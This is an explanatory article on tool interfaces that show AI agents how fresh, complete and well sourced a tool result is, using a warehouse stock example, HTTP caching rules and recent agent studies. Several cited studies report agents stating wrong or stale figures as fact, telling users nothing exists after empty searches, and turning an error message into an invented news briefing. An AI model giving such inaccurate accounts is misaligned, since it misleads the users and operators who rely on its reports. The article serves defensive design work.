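# Designing tool interfaces that show agents how fresh, complete and well sourced a result is

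## What an agent sees of a tool result, and how a fault stays hidden

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it reads the text so far and either answers or calls a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. The tool returns text or structured data, called the tool result, which the model reads at the next step. The agent learns about the current state of a warehouse, a flight or a bank account only from tool results.

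Some tool results are wrong in ways that do not show. For example, a price may be a day old, a list may stop at the hundredth entry, or a figure may belong to a different company. Tool designers can add result metadata, which are fields that describe a result's age, coverage, source or reliability but are not part of the answer. Whether these fields help depends on what happens to the result before it reaches the model.

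### One number, from the warehouse to the model

Suppose a company keeps parts in three warehouses and a customer wants 60 units of part B-114. An agent handling the order calls `get_stock(part="B-114")`, gets back `{"units": 40}`, and tells the customer that the company cannot fill the order. But one warehouse timed out when the inventory service requested its count, so the 40 covers only the other two. The figure is also nine hours old, because it came from a cache, a store of earlier answers kept for reuse. The missing warehouse makes the figure too low, while nine hours of sales would make it too high, so a reader cannot tell whether 40 is an overcount or an undercount.

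The model queries a warehouse indirectly. It emits a structured request, outside code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The data passes through several programs between the warehouse and the model, often written by different people, and any of them can lose information. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, traced such losses through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs that agents can call.

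The chain begins at the source, here the three warehouse databases. A source's data can be vague or mistaken before any other software processes it. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, lists a genome reference database as a habitat, and an agent that looks up where a peptide comes from may repeat that entry.

The API (application programming interface) comes next. It lets one program send requests to another and get structured responses. An API often exposes less than the website that human visitors use. For example, AMPSphere's website shows the predicted probabilities that a peptide kills microbes or damages red blood cells, but its API omits both. Most of the damage in the stock example happens at this point, because the service adds up two counts, stores the sum, and serves it nine hours later in the same format as a complete and current sum.

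The wrapper is the code that turns an outside service into a tool and selects which parts of the response to pass on. Even if the inventory API sent a timestamp and a list of the warehouses that answered, a wrapper that passes on only one number would discard them. Singh and colleagues found this kind of loss in the wrapper for ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease. The API returns an attribute that marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops it.

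The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and builds its context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next step. Anthropic defines an agent harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and Cloudflare lists building the prompt among its usual duties. Context is finite, so a harness may cut a long result short or replace old results with a summary. Singh and colleagues saw single responses nearly as large as the agent's whole context window. A result like `{"units": 40}` is short enough to keep whole, but twenty steps later a summary may reduce it to "40 in stock" and drop any timestamp that the wrapper had kept.

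The model can also misread the results it does receive. ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on where proteins bind to DNA, scores its results on a logarithmic scale of statistical significance. The agent in the audit mistook this score for a general measure of confidence.

In 198 test cases across 15 databases, Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures by hand and attributed 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. The proportion of failed tests does not estimate how often agents meet such faults, because the team chose its tests by searching the documentation for likely failures. This method is also better at finding gaps in an API than model errors. Still, 77 of the 91 failures arose before the harness had received anything, so a better model would not have prevented them.

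### Loud and silent faults

If the inventory service had crashed, the agent would have seen a loud fault, such as a timeout message, an error code or a refusal. A harness that follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* can report such a fault by setting an `is_error` field on the result it passes to the model. In the stock example, nothing triggered that field, because the service returned a number with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and the wrapper expected a number. This is a silent fault, meaning that the tool result is well formed and marked as successful but is wrong, stale or partial. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents under silent tool errors, includes outdated values among these errors, along with shifted numbers and near-identical products that have been swapped.

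Agents handle loud and quiet faults very differently. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, such as file handling, trading and travel booking, and made one tool call go wrong partway through. In the loud versions, the call timed out, the tool was no longer available, or the tool rejected a renamed parameter. In the quiet version, the call succeeded but returned a corrupted value of the right type, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one element.

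Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the loud trials and 58.8% of the quiet ones. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detected quiet faults. A second model judged this from what the agent wrote next, and an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The three loud faults call for quite different responses, but agents detected them at rates within one percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents "watch the channel, not the content".

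Noticing a bad value from its content requires something to compare it with. Some corrupted values in Kraishan's trials gave themselves away, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. The 40 contradicts nothing: it is a plausible stock level for a part, and the agent has no second figure. The evidence of the fault has to come with the result, and a fuller version might look like this:

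```
{
  "units": 40,
  "as_of": "2026-10-07T06:10Z",
  "ttl_seconds": 900,
  "status": "partial",
  "warehouses_asked": 3,
  "warehouses_answered": 2,
  "source": "inventory cache"
}
```

The timestamp and the time-to-live (TTL), the period for which a result may count as fresh, let an agent detect a stale result. If the agent knows it is now 15:10, it can work out that a figure good for fifteen minutes is nine hours old. The two counts show that a warehouse is missing, and the status field distinguishes an incomplete answer from a complete or failed one. The source field gives minimal provenance, the record of where a result came from and what happened to it on the way. Here it shows that the warehouses were not queried at the time of the call.

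Two other kinds of metadata, digests and confidence scores, would have helped little. A digest, or checksum, is a short value computed from data, and it changes when the data changes. The digest would have matched, because the 40 arrived exactly as the cache sent it. Search engines and speech recognisers produce confidence scores as a by-product, but a database lookup does not, so somebody would have had to compute one from the same age and gap.

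### How common the problem is

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial APIs that agents use in production. One search on a people-finding service looked for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. It returned 28,417 people with the vendor's own spellings, `vp` and `51,200`, but none with `vice_president`. With the range written as `51-200`, it returned 160,884 people, the same number as when the request left out the range, because the server had ignored the filter. All four responses had status 200 and no error field.

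To find such cases mechanically, the team compared three requests: one without a given filter, one with a valid value for it, and one with a value altered in a way a language model might plausibly produce. If the altered request returns the same count and first rows as the request with no filter, the server has silently dropped the filter. If it returns nothing while the valid value returns rows, the server has also failed silently, by returning no rows instead of too many. The team scored 219 altered requests across 27 vendors. Excluding those the server interpreted correctly, the outcome depended on how the API's published schema, its machine-readable description, expressed the rule that the request broke. All 111 bad requests produced an error when a program could check the rule, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rule appeared only in a sentence of documentation.

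Most parameters are unprotected. Li and colleagues found a machine-checkable constraint of any sort on 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions.

The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks, such as finding engineers at US companies. The documentation for the department filter gave only one of the eighteen accepted values as an example, and the models missed the right value in all 88 attempts. Of the full agent runs, 94 ended with zero rows. In 11 of those (12%), the agent tried another value before ending the run, but none of the retries worked. Models looking for security staff, for example, went from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", when the accepted value was "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure, though the researchers acknowledge that most answers included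 some hedge. After they added the accepted values to the schema as a fixed list, failures on this filter fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway carried every call. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor, so the comparison measures what a generic checker can enforce, not how careful vendors are. The endpoints were also a convenience sample, all cheap and read-only. The basic observation does not depend on that gateway, though. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

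What such faults look like over months of use is a different matter, and here the evidence is one system. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends digests and alerts over WhatsApp and Discord. Between April and June 2026 it had 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The silence lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu sorts the incidents by mechanism:

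| Mechanism | Incidents |
|---|---|
| An operator skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 |
| A layer of software swallowed an error or stripped it of its cause | 5 |
| The code rested on an assumption that production violated | 4 |
| A model turned an error into a plausible story | 4 |
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 |

An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The cause was a used-up quota at a model provider. The provider's response said so, but three successive programs each passed on less of that response. The timestamp in the stock example is lost in the same way. In the incident that gave the paper its title, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging function wrote the error text where the next program expected data. A model then used that text to write an analysis of a "Hugging Face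 platform crisis", which the user received as a routine briefing about the AI company.

A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught close to none, partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The 70% comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude also drafted the paper.

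Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran a controlled experiment with real files, real databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks and compared four agents' answers with the truth. Over 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 19 to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and asserted a wrong answer as fact in 6 to 26%. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents asserted a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs when the tool returned part of the data with no sign that the rest was missing, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. In one run, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750 dollars.

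Kaynar and colleagues classify that answer as fabrication, though the agent invented nothing. It added up the data it had and treated the total as complete, as the agent with the 40 units did. They call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. None of the four agents ran on a top-tier commercial model, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models, but even DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four, gave a wrong answer as fact in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

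The empty searches in Li and colleagues' tests and the truncated tables in Kaynar and colleagues' tests had no field marking them as suspect. The first of two questions that recur throughout this subject is therefore whether the interface can show the fault at all. It can do so only if some program in the chain has a record of how old the data is or what is missing, and can pass that information into the agent's context. Instructions to the agent can't replace that information. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to invent a value, the rate of wrong assertions fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% on partial data.

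Kaynar and colleagues tested whether agents behave differently when a tool result shows that something went wrong. They varied only what the faulty call returned, at the same point in the same tasks. When the call returned misleading partial data, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 35.2% of runs. They still did so in 16.0% of runs when the call returned an explicit notice that the data was unavailable.

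## Timestamps, age and expiry: the model of HTTP caching

To show that a stock figure is old, a tool designer must attach a time to it, but a single figure has several times to choose from. Suppose a worker takes 20 units of part B-114 off a shelf at 05:20 and a clerk enters the withdrawal at 05:50. At 06:10 the inventory service reads the warehouse counts, adds them up and allows caches to reuse the sum for fifteen minutes. The agent calls `get_stock` at 15:10 and receives that sum, 40.

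| Kind of time | In the stock example | Nearest HTTP field |
|---|---|---|
| Event: something changed in the world | 05:20 | none |
| Record: the source wrote the change down | 05:50 | `Last-Modified` |
| Copy: a service, index or cache copied the data | 06:10 | `Date` |
| Fetch: the tool obtained the result | 15:10 | `Date` plus `Age` |
| Expiry: permission to reuse the copy ends | 06:25 | `Expires`, or `Date` plus `max-age` |

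A field called `timestamp` could hold any of these five times. The fetch time is the easiest for a wrapper to supply, since it only has to read its own clock, but it makes a nine-hour-old stock count look current. The record time can make a current count look old. If nobody has touched a part for three weeks, a count that the service read one second ago would carry a three-week-old date. For a web search, the event time may matter most, since a page indexed this morning can describe last year's prices.

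More specific names help only if somebody defines them. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most web APIs use, has a field called `Last-Modified`. In the early HTTP/1.0 specification, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, the field's exact meaning depends on the sender. It can be the time a file changed on disk, the last update to a database record, the newest change among several parts, or the last change in a program's internal state.

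*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) gives the time of the newest change to any part as the usual Last-Modified value for a response built from several parts. That suits a cache that needs to know whether anything has changed, but it can hide an out-of-date count in a stock total. If one warehouse recorded a sale at 06:09 and the service was still using another's count from the previous evening, the field would show 06:09. To judge how far the total may have drifted, a reader needs the time of the oldest read among the parts.

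### How a cache calculates age

An HTTP response consists of content and header fields, which are named lines of metadata. Caches may sit anywhere between the origin server, which produces the response, and the program that requested it. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *HTTP Caching*, the current internet standard, define a response's age as the time since the origin server generated it or last confirmed it. The response is fresh while its age is less than its freshness lifetime. Here the origin server is the inventory service, and its response might look like this:

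```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Wed, 07 Oct 2026 06:10:00 GMT
Last-Modified: Wed, 07 Oct 2026 05:50:00 GMT
ETag: "b114-r881"
Cache-Control: max-age=900

{"units": 40}
```

`Date` is the time on the service's clock when it generated the response. An origin server with a clock must send this field with every successful response, and the compliance test *date header* checks this. A cache takes the freshness lifetime from the first of these it finds: `s-maxage` (for caches that serve more than one user), `max-age`, or the `Expires` date minus `Date`. In this case the lifetime is 900 seconds.

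If the service had sent none of these, the cache could have guessed how long the result would stay fresh. Fielding and colleagues recommend a guess no longer than a fraction of the time since the last modification, typically 10%. That gives two minutes at 06:10, twenty minutes after the last change, and three days for a part that last moved thirty days ago. The guess assumes that data which has not changed for a long time will stay unchanged, so a wrapper that passes on the resulting expiry time should not present it as the source's own.

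The cache also needs the age. Suppose the response passes through a gateway, which keeps a copy for two minutes, and then reaches the inventory cache. The inventory cache sends its request at 06:12:00 and gets the response at 06:12:02, with an added field, `Age: 120`, which is the gateway's estimate of the age in seconds. When the agent's call arrives at 15:10:00, the inventory cache calculates:

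```
apparent_age          = max(0, 06:12:02 - 06:10:00) =    122 s
response_delay        = 06:12:02 - 06:12:00         =      2 s
corrected_age_value   = 120 + 2                     =    122 s
corrected_initial_age = max(122, 122)               =    122 s
resident_time         = 15:10:00 - 06:12:02         = 32,278 s
current_age           = 122 + 32,278                = 32,400 s
response_is_fresh     = (900 > 32,400)              = false
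```

The cache estimates the initial age in two ways because either can fail. `apparent_age` depends on the two machines' clocks agreeing, while `corrected_age_value` depends on every earlier cache having reported an `Age`. If the gateway had omitted `Age`, the second estimate would have been 2 seconds, but the first would still have been 122. If the service's clock had been five minutes fast, the first estimate would have been 0, but the second would still have been 122. The standard lets a cache rely on the `Age` estimate alone, but taking the larger value is safer when a route may include very old caches. `Age` fields can still be missing in newer software, and Nakamura (2024), in *Cache*, proposed a patch to add the calculation to the web server freenginx.

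### Checking a copy against its source

Once a copy has expired, the cache can check whether it is still valid without downloading it again. The `ETag` field holds an entity tag, a label that the origin server chooses for the current version of its data. The cache sends the label back in a conditional request, with the field `If-None-Match: "b114-r881"`. If the server still has the same version, it replies with status 304 (Not Modified) and no content, and the copy's age starts again from zero. Otherwise it sends the new data. A `Last-Modified` time can be used the same way, but it is only precise to one second, so if the data changes twice within a second, the cache can miss the later change.

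Fielding distinguishes strong validators, which change whenever the content does, from weak ones, which might not. Revision numbers and content digests make good strong validators. He illustrates weak validators with a weather report that changes every second. The server can give many successive versions the same label so that caches can keep one for a reasonable time. The choice depends on which differences matter to users, which only the people who run the service can judge.

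Entity tags can also protect a write. The mailing-list message *ETags, If-Match and database versions* explains that `If-None-Match` is for caching, while `If-Match` makes an update succeed only if the data still has the entity tag that the client saw. Suppose an agent reads a stock record, reasons for two minutes and then reserves 40 units. If its request includes `If-Match` and another buyer has changed the record in the meantime, the server refuses the update, and neither side has to calculate the record's age.

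The HTTP caching standard requires a cache without a clock to check a stored response with the origin server every time it uses it. A language model has no clock either, apart from any times the harness writes into its context, so rechecking stored results before each use is a sensible default for consequential actions.

A successful check shows that the copy matches what the origin server would send now, but the origin server's data may be wrong. If the inventory service's own total still left out one warehouse, every check would confirm the 40.

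### Serving stale copies on purpose

A cache that followed these rules would normally not have returned the 40 at 15:10. Fielding and colleagues allow a stale response only if the cache cannot reach the origin server, or if the client or origin server has explicitly permitted it. An origin server can also forbid stale responses with the directive `must-revalidate`. A cache that cannot reach the server must then return an error, usually 504 (Gateway Timeout), so the client can see the failure. Under the standard, servers should use this directive only when skipping the check could cause incorrect operation, such as "a silently unexecuted financial transaction".

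*HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defines two directives that let a cache return an old copy for a limited time. One of them, `stale-if-error`, applies when a request to the server fails. In the paper's example, a response is fresh for 600 seconds and usable after an error for another 1,200. If the server fails at 900 seconds, the client gets the old copy, but after 1,800 seconds it gets the error. If the inventory service had sent `stale-if-error=3600` along with its `max-age=900`, the cache could have returned the 40 after an error until 07:25, and the agent's call at 15:10 would have returned an error if the service was down.

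The other directive, `stale-while-revalidate`, lets a cache return the old copy immediately and fetch a new one in the background. This works well for a website with steady traffic, where the next visitor gets the new copy. But an agent that makes only one call acts on the old copy, because the update comes too late.

An HTTP cache can also report what it did. Nottingham, in *The Cache-Status HTTP Response Header Field*, defined a field to which each cache on the route can add an entry, beginning with the one nearest the origin server. In the stock example it could read:

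```
Cache-Status: Gateway; hit; ttl=780, InventoryCache; hit; ttl=-31500
```

Each `hit` means that the cache answered from its own store, and `ttl` is the freshness lifetime left at that point. The gateway's copy had 780 seconds left. The inventory cache's `ttl` is negative because its copy had expired 31,500 seconds (eight hours and 45 minutes) earlier, so a reader can see that it was stale without doing any arithmetic. But `Cache-Status` is optional and meant for debugging, and operators may leave it out because details of a cache's behaviour can help attackers.

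The name `ttl` is also ambiguous. In `Cache-Status` it means the time remaining, but `ttl_seconds: 900` in the earlier stock result was the whole lifetime. A reader who confused the two would think a nine-hour-old figure had fifteen minutes left. The `ttlMs` field in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, at least includes its unit in its name.

### Why HTTP dropped its staleness warning

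HTTP once had a `Warning` header field for telling the recipient that a response was old. A cache could add it with code 110 for a stale response, 111 if an attempt to check the response had failed, 112 if the cache was deliberately offline, and 113 if the cache had guessed a lifetime of over 24 hours for a response that was already more than 24 hours old. In an early draft, Mogul aimed for warnings to reach the final client intact, even through older proxies that did not support the field.

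In practice, caches rarely sent this warning. In a 2009 discussion about revising the standard, Yves Lafon wanted to make code 110 mandatory, though he conceded that sending it was "almost never done". Nottingham (2009) replied that a client should be able to detect staleness anyway by calculating the lifetime and age itself. Two years later, Nottingham (2011) argued that codes 110 and 113 duplicated other headers and that, as far as he knew, no client or cache implemented 111 or 112. Posnick (2019) found that Chrome and Firefox, after adopting `stale-while-revalidate`, returned stale copies without a `Warning` header, although Nottingham's 2010 definition assumed one. Posnick would have found the information useful as a developer.

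Fielding and colleagues then made the header obsolete because it was "not widely generated or surfaced to users". They noted that most of its information was available from other fields and that the rest was potentially useful but entirely advisory.

The history of the `Warning` header suggests that metadata tends to disappear when no program depends on it. Users eventually complain if a cache ignores `max-age` and serves wrong pages, but leaving out `Warning` broke nothing, so cache developers had little reason to add it. Client developers then had little reason to display a field that rarely arrived. This inference rests on one header, but it applies to any tool with a `stale` flag that neither the harness nor the agent's instructions use.

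Nottingham's argument that the warning was redundant is weaker for agents. It depends on the client receiving all the timing fields, knowing the current time and subtracting correctly. Browser code can do this reliably, but a language model may receive only what the wrapper has kept, so a plain statement that the result is stale could give it information it cannot work out for itself.

### Where the model breaks down for agents

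HTTP's rules govern caches and don't necessarily apply to what an application does with a response afterwards. Fielding and colleagues give the example of a browser's Back button, which can show an earlier page even after the page has expired. An agent's context works in much the same way. A result that arrives with `age_seconds: 60` still reads 60 two hours later, because no program adds the time the result has spent in the context. An absolute time such as `as_of` stays correct, but the model then needs the current time and must do the subtraction. If the harness wrote the current time at the start of a long task, that time will be out of date by the end.

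Agents also change the data they read. After a successful write, a cache must discard or recheck its copy of the address that the write went to. It doesn't have to do so for related addresses, and the write has no effect on caches it didn't pass through. If an agent posts an order for 10 units to `/orders` and then reads `/stock/B-114`, it may get the old count, even from a cache that follows every rule and even within the fifteen minutes. An agent that concludes from the old count that the order failed could place it twice. A wrapper can avoid this by requesting an uncached read after any write that affects stock.

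This example also shows that a fresh result can be false. A TTL sets how long a cache may reuse a copy, but the copy can become false within that time. Server operators usually choose a lifetime in which they expect no significant change to the data, but 30 of the 40 units could sell one minute after the count. A count can also still be right nine hours after it expired. Fielding and colleagues note that an `Expires` date doesn't imply that the resource will change at, before or after that time.

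An acceptable age also depends on the task. Fifteen minutes may be fine for a web page that says a part is in stock, but too long for promising a customer 60 units. In HTTP, a client can include `max-age=60` in a request to indicate that it prefers a response no more than a minute old, but caches may ignore this. A tool can offer a stricter version as a parameter, such as `max_age_seconds`, and return an error if it cannot meet the limit.

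### A minimal set of freshness fields

For a tool that reports a current state, such as a stock level or a balance, these points lead to four fields:

```
{
  "units": 40,
  "as_of": "2026-10-07T06:10:00Z",
  "returned_at": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
  "fresh_until": "2026-10-07T06:25:00Z",
  "stale_on_return": true
}
```

The most important field is `as_of`, because no later program can reconstruct it. The tool's description should define it as the time when the service read the source. For a total, it should be the oldest of the times when the service read the parts. The wrapper can fill in `returned_at` from its own clock, which gives the model a current time to compare with `as_of`. `fresh_until` replaces `ttl_seconds` because a duration is useless without its starting point, and the wrapper should omit it when the source gives no lifetime. Tools that report events, such as news searches,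 should also return the time of each event.

A program could calculate `stale_on_return` from the other fields, as Nottingham argued about code 110, but including it saves the model from having to do so. The name includes "on return" because the flag never updates. A value of `true` remains correct, but a result marked `false` can expire while it is in the context.

The entity tag can stay out of the context because `b114-r881` contains no useful information for the model. The harness can store the tag and send it with `If-Match` when the agent places the order.

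## Whether agents act on time information

The `as_of` and `fresh_until` fields help only if the agent notices them, works out from the current time that the count of 40 units is nine hours old, and changes its behaviour, for example by requesting a new count. If the agent overlooks the fields, a designer can make them more prominent. If it gets the age wrong, the wrapper can calculate the age instead. If it works out the age correctly but uses the old figure anyway, it needs training, better instructions or a program that enforces the limit.

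In all three failures the agent uses the old figure, so its answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. Researchers can separate them by doing part of the work for the agent, for example by giving the result's age in plain words instead of a timestamp. If agents do no better with that change, arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. The reasoning that a model writes before answering can also show whether it considered the time.

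### When to call a tool again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents know when an earlier result is too old to reuse. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already called a tool and the user then asks something that the earlier result could answer. The 76 scenarios range from airline baggage rules, which seldom change, to stock-market order books.

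Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the user's last message. The gap averages three seconds, three minutes or three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days or three months in slow ones. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions for which people had a clear preference.

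They ran 18 models on these conversations, with and without a timestamp such as `[2025-12-04T10:22:44Z]` at the start of every message. The score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted a new call and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always calls the tool, or never does, scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. Timestamps helped OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen3 models, but no model scored above 65%.

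Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, but the calls increased in both groups of cases, including the one where people wanted a direct answer. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were of similar size, so they may have treated the number of turns as a sign of age. A designer who adds timestamps and sees more repeat calls could wrongly conclude that the model is accounting for elapsed time.

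Cheng and colleagues also tried writing the elapsed time next to the timestamp, as in "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points, so calculating the age was not the main difficulty. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, and fewer than 16% contained any word about time. A model may use information that it doesn't write down, but these figures suggest that the models mostly failed to consider the time.

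A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to repeat a call helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially, but did little for most other models. Fine-tuning with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, worked better. All five models trained this way, with up to 8 billion parameters, improved greatly on 26 scenarios left out of the training, so even small models can learn to use timestamps.

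TicToc measures agreement with human preferences, not whether the old result was still true. It also penalises a needless call as heavily as a missed one. An agent that rereads the stock level before every order would lose points for some of those calls, although a second lookup does much less harm than promising a customer an item that is out of stock.

### Age fields inside a tool result

TicToc puts the time on messages, whereas a wrapper would put it in the tool result. *TRAP* (2026), a security study, includes a small test of putting time information in the result. An agent received an old tool result from another task, with or without fields describing its age and version. When the result was very old, the agent took a wrong action in all ten trials without the fields and in six of ten with them. One field read `result_age=high_stale`, so the agent did not need to calculate the age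 in the six trials where it still failed. The fields made no difference for results of intermediate age. Ten trials per condition are too few to establish the size of the effect.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested a related setting, in which agents could verify only some of their stored memories before making a decision. Freshness metadata did not measurably direct their checks towards the outdated memory in 25 runs per condition for each model. The result is consistent with no effect or a small effect in either direction.

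Dates may matter more when the context contains several versions of the same fact. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agent memory, the harm from contradictory entries depended on their order and on whether they showed the year. When the entries showed no dates, the scores of two memory set-ups differed by 29.5 and 65.6 points, even though both ranked the same entry first for every query.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, compared stale results with other tool faults. Their software records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response changed. The 120 scenarios cover twelve types of fault, with ten scenarios each. To pass, an agent had to point out that stale data might be out of date, report a contradiction instead of picking one value, and not treat an empty result as proof that nothing exists. The table shows how many of the ten scenarios each agent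 passed:

| Agent | Timeout | Stale | Contradictory | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between calls | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

DeepSeek had the best total across all twelve faults but did no better than the others on stale data. Each cell has ten scenarios, so a difference of one or two means little. Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale, contradictory and empty scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat these findings as a hypothesis.

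In one scenario, agents were asked for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool would normally return about 1.43 billion for 2024, but the altered response gave the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion. Only the `year` field showed that the figure was out of date. DeepSeek pointed out that the census was not current and added the 2024 estimate, while GPT-4.1 mini answered with a figure for April 2024. Llama and both Gemini agents presented the census count as current.

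Llama's answer gave the "current population" as about 1.21 billion, "based on the 2011 census". The agent had evidently read the date, because it repeated the date to the user, but it failed to act on that information. Even without a precise age, the year was enough to show that the count could not be the latest.

Mazumder and Lia then tried several safeguards on Llama. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 with every safeguard, alone or combined. A stale result produces no error to trigger a retry. They suggest checking timestamps in the harness instead.

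*Data Facts* (2026) tested a fixed rule that rejects data older than its TTL. Wrong decisions fell from 37.6% to 8.8% of queries. The size of that drop is doubtful, because the published counts don't match the stated detection rate, and TTLs of 60, 300 and 600 seconds gave identical results. Still, the rule calculates the data's age and rejects stale data without relying on the model.

### Links and tokens that expire

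An old stock figure may still be right, but an expired download link no longer works. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, studied tool results that an agent must use before a deadline and pass on unchanged. They call these observation contracts and define each one by four parts:

```
C = (o, t_issue, τ, π)

o        the artifact, such as a link or login token
t_issue  the time when the service issued it
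τ        its time-to-live
π        an integrity test, which returns 1 for a valid copy

A later use of copy o' at time t' satisfies C if
t_issue <= t' < t_issue + τ   and   π(o') = 1
```

In the benchmark, π compares digests, so changing a single character makes a copy invalid. Validity is independent of timeliness, since an agent can submit a perfect copy too late or a damaged copy in time.

The 33 tasks imitate common web services, including temporary download links, login tokens and limits on how often a client may send requests. More than two-thirds of the tasks combine time pressure with exact copying. A virtual clock sets the time in each task, so network delays can't change the outcome. A program determines success from the server's record of requests, not from the agent's account. In one example, an agent receives three links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes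 8 seconds. The agent can finish all three if it starts with the 10-second link, but that link expires if the agent leaves it until last.

Wang and colleagues ran 38 models three times on each task, giving 99 runs per model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 77 successes (77.8%), followed by GPT-5.2 with 74. GPT-5 had 70 successes, but its successor GPT-5.1 had only 48, so a newer version can do worse on these tasks.

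The most common failure varied with ability. Mid-ranking models most often failed by giving wrong values, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 most often failed by using an artifact after it had expired. Of the five tasks the benchmark classes as mainly about timing, Opus 4.6, the strongest model, still passed four in every run, so this pattern doesn't mean it usually missed deadlines. Of its 22 failures, 21 came from seven tasks it never passed, and the published task tables show no model passing four of those seven.

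"Integrity" failures include incorrect values, missing fields and retries made too early, as well as altered bytes. Of GPT-5.1's 51 failures, 21 were wrong values and only four were altered tokens.

Software between the agent and the service can also alter a link. It may cut off a long link, insert a line break, re-encode a character or reorder the parameters, and the agent can't see that the server received something different. No model could reproduce an 8,192-byte link from earlier in a conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend that the harness store the link and give the model a short handle, such as `@HANDLE:url_1`, so the model never has to copy the link. Software replaces the handle with the original link when the agent uses it.

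They also tested whether feedback helps by having GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs. It succeeded in 6 with no hint, 8 when told the correct type of failure, and 5 when told a wrong one. The correct hint made no difference for the nine runs that had failed because something expired, since two succeeded with it and two without it. These numbers are small, but the proposed explanation is plausible, since telling an agent that it waited too long doesn't tell it what to do next.

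ContractBench doesn't compare the same task with and without a visible expiry time, so it can't show whether an agent overlooked a deadline, misjudged how much time had passed or planned its steps badly. Misjudging the time would be unsurprising, because a model has no access to how long its own output takes to generate (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026).

### Changes between the decision and the action

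Even an agent that checks every age correctly can act on information that has since become false. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, distinguish six times in the life of a decision: when somebody wrote the evidence, when the agent last verified it, when it decided, when it could last revise the decision, when the action took place, and when the outcome became known. The age of the evidence at the time of action has two parts:

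```
Δ_fresh = time from verification to decision
Δ_act   = time from decision to action

P(fact still holds at action) = e^(-λ(Δ_fresh + Δ_act))
```

λ is the rate at which the fact changes, which the formula assumes is constant. Suppose a stock level changes on average once every ten hours, so λ is 0.1 per hour, and the agent will place its order five hours after deciding. Even if the agent verifies the count at the moment it decides, so that `Δ_fresh` is zero, the count has a 61% chance (e^-0.5) of still being right when the order goes out. A fresher result can't raise that chance, so the agent has to check again before acting or be notified when the count changes.

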